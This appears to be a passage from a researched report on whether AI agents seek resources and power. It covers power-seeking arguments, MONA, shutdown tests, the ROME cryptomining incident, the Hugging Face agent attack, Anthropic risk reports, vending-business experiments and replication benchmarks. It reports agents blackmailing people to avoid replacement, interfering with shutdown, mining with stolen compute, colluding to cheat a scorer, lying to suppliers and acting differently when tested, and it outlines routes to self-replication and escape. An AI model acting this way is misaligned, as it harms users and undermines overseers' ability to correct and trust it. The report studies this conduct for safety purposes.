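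His next objection is a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, which the agent can never leave. Dreamland contains more outcomes than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. Either this gives developers an easy way to make agents harmless, or the conclusion is absurd because any sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In the second case, we can't draw conclusions about shutdown from the number of states either.

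The same trick works on the three-option example. If we describe the same world more finely, splitting state A into three states with separate random rewards, the detour no longer leads to more options than A does. The chance that the detour is best then falls from 0.75g to g³/2, or from 74% to 49% at g = 0.99.

A defender can answer that only differences likely to matter for the agent's goal should count. By that standard, the case for money is much stronger than the case for Dreamland, since a hospital, a factory and an army differ in ways that matter for most goals. But this answer requires some knowledge of the agent's goals, which the theorems were supposed to make unnecessary.

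Thorstad's last objection is that reordering an agent's possible rewards does not show how it will behave, because it acts on the rewards it has. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could commit countless crimes against her, so if his values were shuffled at random, nearly all of the results would favour some crime. That doesn't mean he came close to being a criminal, because his upbringing did not shuffle his values at random, and adding more crimes to the list would not make him more dangerous.

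Turner and colleagues had partly conceded this in their paper, noting that some reorderings are more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They replied that designers may still find it hard to specify one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli's result does not settle the matter, because a developer who tries to specify a harmless goal and fails does not end up with one picked uniformly from all possible goals. Goals close to the intended one might be almost as harmless, or they might share some feature, such as too little concern for people outside the task, that leads many of them towards the same harmful behaviour. Which is more likely depends on how training shapes goals.

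## Whether trained AI systems would have such goals

Developers train a language model to predict a vast amount of text, then reward it for good answers and finished tasks, rather than writing a goal into it. Both stages adjust billions of numbers, and nobody can yet reliably identify a goal by inspecting them. The resource argument assumes an agent that cares about the distant future, so it applies to real systems only if training produces such an agent, or at least one that behaves the same way.

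### How training could produce a long-term goal

Reinforcement learning works in episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task. Training favours the behaviour with the highest expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … (up to the end of the episode)

where r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ the reward for the second, and γ the discount factor. An agent can learn from this to accept a poor step now for a better result later. Rewards after the end of the episode do not appear in the sum, so ten-minute tasks give an agent no reason to plan for next week. Three-day tasks do give it a reason to spend the first day gathering whatever will raise its score on the third. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode, meaning that it could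 score higher if it could set them directly.

Developers can hardly train agents on tasks that last years, because each round of attempts would take years to score. An agent would have to learn a goal that spans years on shorter tasks and then apply it more widely. Suppose a developer trains agents to run a simulated shop and scores their profit after 30 days. One agent might come to care about profit on day 30, and another about profit in general. The two act alike until they face a choice such as whether to refit the shop on day 25, which would cost money immediately and pay off in the second month. The second agent refits the shop and gets a lower score, so training tends to correct it if such choices come up often enough.

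The correction could fail if the second agent understood that it was in training. It could then skip the refit to protect its score and return to pursuing long-term profit after training. Its scores would match the first agent's, so they could not be used to tell the two agents apart. Safety researchers call this scheming. Scheming requires an agent that already has a long-term aim, so it better explains how such an aim might survive training than how it arises.

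A model might instead pick up long-term goals from its training text. Dario Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, that models absorb a huge range of human-like motives, or "personas", from what people have written. People save for old age, build up companies and fear death, and a model that has learned to imitate them might do the same without being rewarded for it. The text also includes many stories of AI systems that rebel. Amodei suggests that a model could end up with a power-hungry personality, much as some people enjoy being masterminds more than they enjoy what their schemes bring them. Such an agent would gather resources even if they served no further goal.

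### How training could produce something else

The same training could produce an agent whose only goal is to finish its current task. It might cheat or overspend to do so, but it would have no use for money once the task was over. Most training rewards only finishing the current task, since each episode begins with a new task and no memory of the last.

Training could also produce deference. Developers can reward an agent for asking before it takes a risky step and for accepting correction. An agent that had learned this well could run a business for years and still hand over the accounts when told to. But developers can only reward deference in situations they can stage, and they can't stage one in which the agent really could keep control for good. Nobody would therefore have observed its behaviour in the situation that matters most.

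A model might also have no overall goal, only habits that different situations trigger. It might be frugal when it writes code and extravagant when it plans a marketing campaign, without weighing one against the other. The resource argument does not directly apply to such a model, because the model does not compare whole futures by a single standard. This possibility becomes less likely as tasks get longer, since an agent whose habits conflict will fail at them. Amodei accepts that models become more coherent as they take on longer work. But an agent can be coherent within each task without having an aim that connects its tasks.

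### The disagreement between Amodei and MIRI

Amodei argues that AI systems could do dangerous things unprompted, since models have already shown deception, blackmail, obsessions and cheating that their developers did not want. He rejects the view that this could never happen because developers train AI systems to do what people ask, just as a robot vacuum cleaner does not turn on its owner.

According to the other view, training inevitably leads to power-seeking. Developers train a model on many different tasks, and because gaining power helps with many of them, the model learns either to want power or to reason its way to seeking it, whatever the task. It then treats the real world as one more task. Amodei regards this as a vague argument that people mistake for a proof. He says its main hidden assumption is that a model pursues a single, coherent, narrow goal and derives everything else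 from it. He thinks later training mostly selects among personas the model has already learned, and can also teach it how to carry out tasks, so it does not have to derive its methods from its goals.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, takes nearly the opposite position. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, forecast human extinction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training a system to solve hard problems rewards it for pursuing a result despite obstacles, and that a system that does this well enough behaves as though it wants things. They also argue that what it wants will be only loosely related to what its developers rewarded. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy, though people now make sweeteners that supply almost no energy.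 On this view, a model's pleasant manner in conversation is poor evidence of what it would do if it had far more options.

The two sides disagree about whether an agent is shaped more by the character it learns from text or by the pressure to succeed in training. Amodei reports an Anthropic experiment in which Claude was told not to cheat but learned to cheat in training anyway. It then behaved destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. When Anthropic changed the instructions to invite the cheating, cheating still earned reward but no longer implied anything bad about the model's character, and the wider misbehaviour did not follow. This would be hard to explain if a model's goals depended only on what training rewards, so it supports Amodei's view. The experiment also supports MIRI's point that developers do not simply get what they intend, and it used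 a model far weaker than those MIRI's argument concerns.

Amodei's essay is less opposed to the pessimists than its tone suggests. He accepts that models pick up many strange behaviours, that some of these will be coherent and persistent, and that some will be destructive. A model might take an idea about animal rights to a murderous extreme, or decide that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everybody. He considers misalignment a real risk, though not inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles". The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, praised much of the essay but objected that Amodei does not engage with the pessimists' actual arguments. The objection has some force, because a conclusion may still be likely even if the argument for it falls short of proof.

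In the moderate version, the danger depends partly on how many models people build. If each new model had an independent 2% chance of acquiring a persistent, destructive aim, the chance that at least one of 20 models had one would be 1 – 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The 2% is only an illustration, and the chances would not be independent because, as Amodei points out, companies share training methods, which may fail in the same way everywhere. Shared failures would make it more likely that either no model had such an aim or many did.

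### Training for the next step only

If long-term goals are dangerous, developers could try to avoid rewarding them. Farquhar and colleagues propose a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA credits it with

(immediate reward) + (approval)

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later, made without seeing the outcome. An agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. It gains nothing from an early step whose only purpose is to make cheating possible later.

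The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they were too easy. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests that almost any program would pass. Its training scores were high, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. Under MONA, the model scored lower in training but wrote better programs.

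In another setting, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without information about nationality, even though a monitor penalised any mention of it. It had learned to describe the same facts more favourably for some nationalities than for others. Under MONA, it scored about as well as possible without that information, and changing the nationality on a form did not change its decisions.

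The last setting was a simple grid in which an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent can score twice by blocking the camera with a box, which is worth doing if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while agents that looked only one step ahead, guided by approval, did not.

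MONA fails if the overseer's approval depends on results. When the researchers based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model had finished the loan task, the model learned to signal the nationality to that copy. MONA also does not prevent misbehaviour that earns reward in a single step. It removes only the incentive that comes from reward, so a motive the model picked up from text could remain.

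MONA also makes agents less useful. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a match where it played a move that expert players at first took for a blunder. An overseer would not have approved that move in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. The more an AI system's abilities exceed its overseers', the more good plans of this kind it would miss, along with more dangerous ones. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems and prefer better monitoring for them. A company under commercial pressure might never decide to switch to MONA.

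MONA would not stop an agent from gathering resources either. An overseer would approve of acquiring a larger budget or more computing power if they thought it would help with a project. MONA limits an agent to accumulation that its overseer understands, which helps only if the overseer would object to dangerous accumulation.

### Limited tasks and indifference to shutdown

Developers can also give an agent a task with a deadline, a budget and a clear end. The deadline discourages the agent from saving, but it also makes the agent a poor manager of a business, because it will not train staff or buy equipment if the benefits pay off after it. The owner could assign a series of short tasks to different agents and tell each one to leave things in good order for the next. The project would then have a long planning horizon again, even though no single agent did.

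Another proposal aims to remove the agent's interest in staying on without changing its horizon. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has suggested building agents that have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Suppose an agent will achieve 10 units of its goal if people shut it down after one day, and 30 if it runs for two. It can give up 1 unit to make shutdown after the first day less likely. An ordinary agent does so if this reduces the chance of shutdown by more than 5 percentage points, since 5% of the 20-unit difference is 1. Thornley's agent compares 9 with 10 in the one-day case and 29 with 30 in the two-day case. It has no preference between running for one day and running for two, so giving up the unit only leaves it worse off.

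This preference would reduce an agent's usefulness less than a short horizon would, because the agent still does its best for as long as it runs. It would remove a motive for resisting shutdown but not the motive for gathering resources, since an agent that runs for two days still does better with more money on both days. Developers would also have to instil the preference through training, and it is uncertain what training produces.

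### Blackmail and shutdown tests

An agent with a lasting goal should pursue it across different tasks, continue after a task ends, and sometimes accept a lower score to advance it. An agent taking a shortcut should stop once the task is done or the shortcut no longer helps. Most published tests are too short to tell the two apart.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe experiments from 2025 in which models from across the industry blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. In the best-known scenario, a model working as an email assistant at a fictional company read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. When the researchers asked it to say whether it thought the situation was real, it blackmailed him in about 55% of the runs in which it said yes and 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested.

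In a simpler test in 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models a series of easy mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When also instructed to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test with instructions stating that the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the resistance disappeared. The model seems mostly to have been trying to complete its assignment, since a strong goal of staying on should not have depended so much on the wording.

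Critics object that such scenarios lead models into bad behaviour by leaving them one obvious way out, so that a model trained on thousands of thrillers continues the story. Amodei answers that ordinary training might contain similar traps, which would look obvious only afterwards, and he notes that Claude's reaction to its own cheating appeared in real production training environments. His answer shows why the tests matter, but it doesn't show that the models have lasting goals. A model that resorts to blackmail because the scenario resembles a thriller is still dangerous, but unlike a model with a lasting goal of survival, it would not go on preparing for the next threat.

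Contrived scenarios can exaggerate a problem, but tests can also conceal one, because models may behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised tests during Anthropic's pre-release checks. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it believed it was not being evaluated, its behaviour got worse.

In 2026, Lynch and colleagues added four failures from new simulations, in which agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, coached whistleblowers, and mislabelled transcripts to shape what happened later. None involved gathering resources. The mislabelling comes closest to a long-term aim, because any benefit would come after the agent's task had ended.

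### A training run that mined cryptocurrency

Unrequested behaviour is harder to dismiss when it occurs outside a contrived test. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the training of an agent called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's security systems reported suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team suspected an outside attacker or a misconfiguration, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The researchers then compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had probed internal networks, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, and used some of the graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

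No instruction had mentioned mining or outside connections, and the tasks did not require them. The researchers call these events "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. The word "instrumental" implies that the behaviour served some purpose, but mining coins did not help with the agent's tasks. The agent may have been pursuing money for some aim of its own, or it may have been repeating something from its training text, which probably describes many cases of intruders using other people's servers to mine. Trial and error also produces a lot of useless behaviour, and an agent that tries thousands of commands will sometimes run harmful ones.

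Knowing what the agent did with the coins it mined would help to show whether it had a lasting goal or only a habit. An agent with a lasting goal would have to keep the coins somewhere it could reach in a later episode, and then spend them. The mining recurred over several runs, but that would also happen if it were a habit. The incident is good evidence that training can lead an agent to take computing power without being asked, but weak evidence that the agent had a plan for it.

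### The motives behind the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The records of this incident provide far more evidence about motive because they include the agents' written reasoning. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

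OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, which the benchmark contained by mistake. They had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had set up no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

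The investigators had AI agents label the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave for joining. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
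| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was labeled as understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and as finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels closely.

The agents seem to have been looking for a shortcut, since nearly everything they did was meant to help them pass a test that would end within days. One leading coordinator appeared to lose interest in the attack when it turned up nothing useful for cheating. Even so, two-thirds of the sample wanted infrastructure or credentials, which are useful for many purposes. Agents can evidently seek general-purpose resources for a goal only a few days away, so a short horizon does not prevent them from accumulating resources, though it limits how long they continue.

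Agents shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores, and some wrote of wanting to make the "collective" more capable. An agent running low on budget passed its notes to another with the same task, and that agent then directed hundreds of others. Several agents volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs, reasoning that the results would help the rest.

This differs from the self-preservation that the classic argument predicts. But an aim that many copies share does not depend on any one of them surviving, and sacrificing a copy can be a sensible way to pursue it. The joint project is a small example of an aim persisting through handovers, because it outlasted some of the agents that began it. It lasted only a few days, so it does not show that such an aim could persist for months.

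The agents showed little restraint, and the goal of passing mostly overrode any deference they had learned. They often wrote that the attack was out of scope, and the investigators found one that refused to take part. Another asked the group whether it should email a researcher for access to some data, and a fellow agent vetoed this as social engineering. At most six of the roughly 1,300 transcripts showed an agent considering whether to alert people, and none did so.

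METR was not asked to establish how training had produced this behaviour, and it could not run new experiments on the main model involved, which OpenAI describes as "highly persistent". In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot, perhaps the last people will get. A reader replied that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks. The two opinions are compatible, because developers want persistence for long tasks, and the same persistence made these agents carry on after they had recognised that they should stop.

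The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions a separate report of 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions and, in some cases, tried to hide it. METR wants investigators of such cases to determine whether particular reinforcement learning training caused the behaviour, and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. Without those answers, a count of incidents is weak evidence about the agents' ultimate goals.

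### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic has to judge the goals of its own models every few months, when it publishes a Risk Report. The second report came out on August 14, 2026, and covers the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents.

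Anthropic's wording had become less reassuring over the several months before the change. In February 2026, it called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In its spring report on Claude Mythos Preview, it called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and said that it would have to work faster on safeguards to keep risks low. These grades have no numbers attached, so nobody can say how much larger a "low" risk is than a "very low" one.

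The case for a low rating treats misalignment that Anthropic knows about separately from misalignment it might have missed. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on LessWrong, explains both parts. Anthropic claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The commentary takes this to mean that the models have misbehaved in worrying but not catastrophic ways, that they seem to have no goals beyond doing well at their assigned task, and that Anthropic has seen no evidence of covert misalignment. Anthropic also claims that unknown misalignment is very unlikely to be both severe and present throughout a model's behaviour.

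Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February had already made a similar argument, based on experience with earlier models, what training rewards, and the difficulty researchers have had in deliberately producing coherently or subtly misaligned models. It concluded that Anthropic's models had no dangerous coherent goals, only limited misalignment that depended on context.

The claim about known misalignment fits the Hugging Face records, which also show agents trying too hard to succeed at their tasks. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because those agents did serious damage without having any goal beyond their tasks. The commentary also notes two gaps: a model that deliberately underperforms to hide its abilities is inherently hard to catch, and when Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Claude Mythos 5 at the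 UK's AI Security Institute.

The claim about unknown misalignment depends on how good the tests are. If *p* is the chance, before testing, that a model has a severe hidden aim, and *d* the chance that the tests would reveal it, then the chance that remains after the tests find nothing is

p(1 – d) / (1 – pd)

If the chance that a model has such goals is 5% before testing, clean results reduce it to about 0.5% if the tests would catch nine such models in ten, to 2.6% if they would catch half, and only to 4.5% if they would catch one in ten. Tests are less likely to catch a model that recognises them and wants to pass, and this effect is largest in the cases that people worry about. No outsider knows the share of such models that Anthropic's tests would catch, and Anthropic can only estimate it by planting flaws in models and seeing whether its staff find them.

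A separate discovery suggests that developers may overlook problems in their own systems. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had run 133 million conversations with contractors while its filters against biological weapons were switched off, a gap that its February report had missed. The company thought it very unlikely that this had raised the real-world risk, but said it now saw "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This lapse concerned misuse and nobody was trying to hide it, whereas a misaligned model might try to hide its misalignment.

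In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found some of Anthropic's disclosures alarming but was encouraged on balance that the company had revealed so much it could have kept private. According to Axios, the August report also disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than Mythos and which Anthropic does not plan to release. Withholding it protects the public from misuse, but if Anthropic's staff use it for research, it may work where the company's policy considers sabotage most dangerous. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027.

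## How an agent could earn, take and keep resources

An agent that set out to accumulate resources would still have to earn or take them, and then stop people from taking them back. Researchers have tested parts of this ability by putting agents in charge of small businesses and checking whether agents can copy themselves onto new computers. The best agents now make steady profits in simulated businesses, but their record in real ones is mixed.

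### Kinds of resource and how they convert

Money is the most flexible resource because an agent can exchange it for most of the others.

| Resource | What it makes possible | Ways to get it | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Renting servers, buying goods, paying people | Selling goods or work, fraud, theft | Identity checks, fraud detection, lack of customers |
| Computing power | Running copies, experiments and further training | Renting it, using an employer's machines, breaking in | Price, scarce chips, providers that look for abuse |
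| Access | Reading private data, spending a company's money, changing its software | Permission from users, stolen credentials | Limits on permissions, activity logs, cancelled passwords |
| Copies | Doing more work at once, carrying on after a shutdown | The model's own weights and somewhere to run them | Security around the weights, cost of hardware |
| Human helpers | Physical work, signatures, dealings with officials | Wages, persuasion, deception | Distrust, employment law, helpers who go to the police |

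An agent with money still needs a firm that will rent it servers and a copy of its own weights to run on them. Most leading commercial models run only on computers that the developer or its partners control. An agent built on such a model sends requests to it over the internet, so it has no weights to copy, and the provider can stop it by closing the account. An agent built on an open-weight model doesn't face this barrier, because the developer has published the weights.

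An agent that already has access to resources may not need money to buy them. Inside a company, it may control servers and budgets that an outsider would need years of profit to match. It can also turn these resources into money, as the ROME agent did when it used its developers' graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency.

Human helpers matter partly because the law generally does not let an AI system own property, open a bank account or employ anyone in its own name, so a person or company has to do these things for it. An agent willing to break the law could avoid some of these limits, but fraud draws attention from banks and police that an honest business would not. Every helper also learns something about the operation and might report it.

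### Simulated businesses

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that studies how well AI agents run businesses, built the best-known simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent had to find wholesalers, order stock by email, set prices, and instruct a helper program to fill the machine and collect the cash. Another AI model wrote the wholesalers' replies. Simulated customers bought less when prices rose, and their purchases varied with the weather and the day of the week.

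Each of these jobs is easy, so the test mainly measures whether an agent can keep doing them properly for months. Backlund and Petersson also noted that many dangerous AI scenarios require a system that can acquire capital.

Each model made five runs of up to 2,000 messages. It could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history but could store notes and look them up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, counting cash and unsold stock. The one person who tried the task had five hours and no preparation, and reached $844. GPT-4o ended with $335, less than it started with. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold nothing in one of its runs.

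In that model's shortest run, it treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, and told the helper to stock goods that were not there. It then decided the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Agents rarely recovered from episodes like this. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and when the context window filled up, so a lack of memory does not seem to have caused them.

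Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a full year and adds problems the company had encountered with real vending machines. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Agents have better tools for notes and reminders, and are scored only on their bank balance at the end of the year.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compared three new models with GPT-6 Astra, the leader in September. The new models also competed with one another, each running a vending machine at the same location.

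| Model | Balance after a year alone | Balance when competing | Fees for using the model for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | $104 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | $476 |

The best models now work at a steady rate all year and get good prices by haggling or changing suppliers. Models have improved rapidly. Grok 4.3, a predecessor of Grok 4.7, ended its year with $35.

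According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's balance. The best score has been rising by about $822 a month. At that rate, models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000.

Several models lied to get better prices. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context window or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the lower figures were its old prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in the competitive version, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six games. But GPT-6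 Astra made the most money, and Andon Labs never caught it lying, so an agent doesn't need to be dishonest to do well in this simulation.

A model that recognises that it is in a simulation may behave differently than it would in a real business. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays an Andon Labs post from November about Claude Fable 5.2, which remembered the benchmark's paper and treated failed suppliers and complaining customers as traps. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came 12th. Its suspicion may have hurt its result more than any lack of business skill. The final balance doesn't show which mattered more, and *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a similar test, says more generally that end results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

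The fees in the table are low because many customers share each of an AI company's servers. GPT-6 Sol ended the year with $13,928 more than it started with, 134 times its fees, but an escaped agent would have to rent a whole server. Suppose a suitable one costs $20 an hour, or $175,200 a year. That is nearly 12 times what Astra made from its vending machine, so a lone agent with a similar business would go bankrupt. If the server could run 20 agents at once, each could cover its $8,760 share with such a business and make a profit.

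### Real shops

Real customers have proved harder to handle than simulated ones. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over the company's messaging system. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler.

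Claudius lost money. When a customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and staff repeatedly talked it into discounts. When somebody pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the employee discount, it announced that it would stop offering discount codes, then brought them back within days. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, and it once claimed that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer.

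Anthropic blamed many of these mistakes on poor tools and on training that had made the model too eager to please. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which newer models ran the shop. They could see what each item had cost, keep records on customers and compare suppliers through a web browser. Anthropic also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering requests, one of the most useful changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with losses became rare.

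Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of its manager, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

The agents remained easy to trick. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius, which had no authority to employ anyone, tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. After a confused vote over what to call the manager, it announced that a member of staff had become the real chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in.

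Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters interact with the agent. They manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An agent that earns well can still lose everything if people can persuade it to give its resources away. Throughout the second phase, a person had to approve each purchase because Anthropic never gave Claudius a way to pay.

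Andon Labs has since given an agent more freedom. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that a Claude-based agent called Luna runs using $100,000 and a company credit card. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report, Luna applied for a loan, interviewed job candidates, and found painters online, gave them instructions by phone and paid them. When one candidate remarked that the interviewer's camera was off, Luna replied that it had no face. It didn't always tell candidates that it was an AI system.

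Luna shows that an agent with money can get people to do physical work for it. But Luna relies heavily on a cooperative company, Andon Labs, which signed the lease, obtained the permits and legally employs the staff. When Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs handle the pay.

The shop soon lost about $13,000. Luna calculated that it needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, half of it to cover the rent of $7,500 a month. In September, Slashdot's headline for a summary of an SFGATE news report described a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle, but a human manager could also have failed because of a poor choice of business or location. One shop is therefore weak evidence about agents in general.

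An agent could sell its own work instead of goods, so it would not need to stock or lease a shop. Its income would then depend on how well it worked compared with the people and AI systems that customers can already hire legally. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Customers might still pay for work below that standard if it were cheap, but an escaped agent would have to compete on price with companies that sell the same kind of model openly.

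### Replication tests

A profitable agent is easy to stop if it runs only on one company's computers, but much harder if copies run where its developer cannot reach them. In 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, began testing agents on skills related to replication, and the agents of that time completed only the easiest tasks. Anthropic used similar tasks that year to define the early signs of replication that would trigger ASL-3.

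The UK's AI Security Institute later broke replication down into separate skills. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, tested five models on 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families. The tasks cover four abilities:

- obtaining resources, such as money and computing power
- getting a model's weights out of the place that holds them
- installing and starting a copy on new computers
- keeping the copy running for a long time

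Models could rent servers from cloud providers, write programs that spread themselves, and extract model weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass the identity checks that financial firms make on new customers and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, but that the ability could soon emerge if models improved in these areas or had help from people.

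The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when the researchers used only the hardest versions. These scores are generous because a model passed if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and an agent outside a test may not get that many. If each attempt has an independent 7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 – 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%, so a model can score above 50% while failing more than nine attempts in ten.

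The institute later reported that success on component tasks had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It cautioned that this did not mean models could replicate in real-world conditions. One reason is that each test covers a single step, whereas an agent replicating itself must complete every step. If replication took four steps and an agent had an independent 5% chance at each, it would complete all four about once in 160,000 tries. At 60% a step, it would do so about once in eight. The chance of completing every step therefore grows by a much larger factor than the scores on single steps, but remains far below them.

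The steps are probably not independent. A model that is good at one may be good at all of them, which would raise its chance of completing the chain. But a single step that the model nearly always fails, such as a strict identity check, would block the chain even if the model did well on every other step.

### A model of growth and shutdown

Starting one copy outside a developer's control would not be enough for an agent to last. The copies would have to replace themselves at least as fast as people shut them down. Suppose each copy earns enough to start *s* new copies a month on average, and people shut down copies at a rate of *d* a month. The number of copies N then changes by (s – d) × N a month, and after *t* months it is

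N(t) = N(0) × e^((s – d)t)

With d = 0.15, a population of 1,000 copies shrinks to about 549 in a year if s = 0.10 and grows to about 1,820 if s = 0.20. It stays at 1,000 if s = 0.15.

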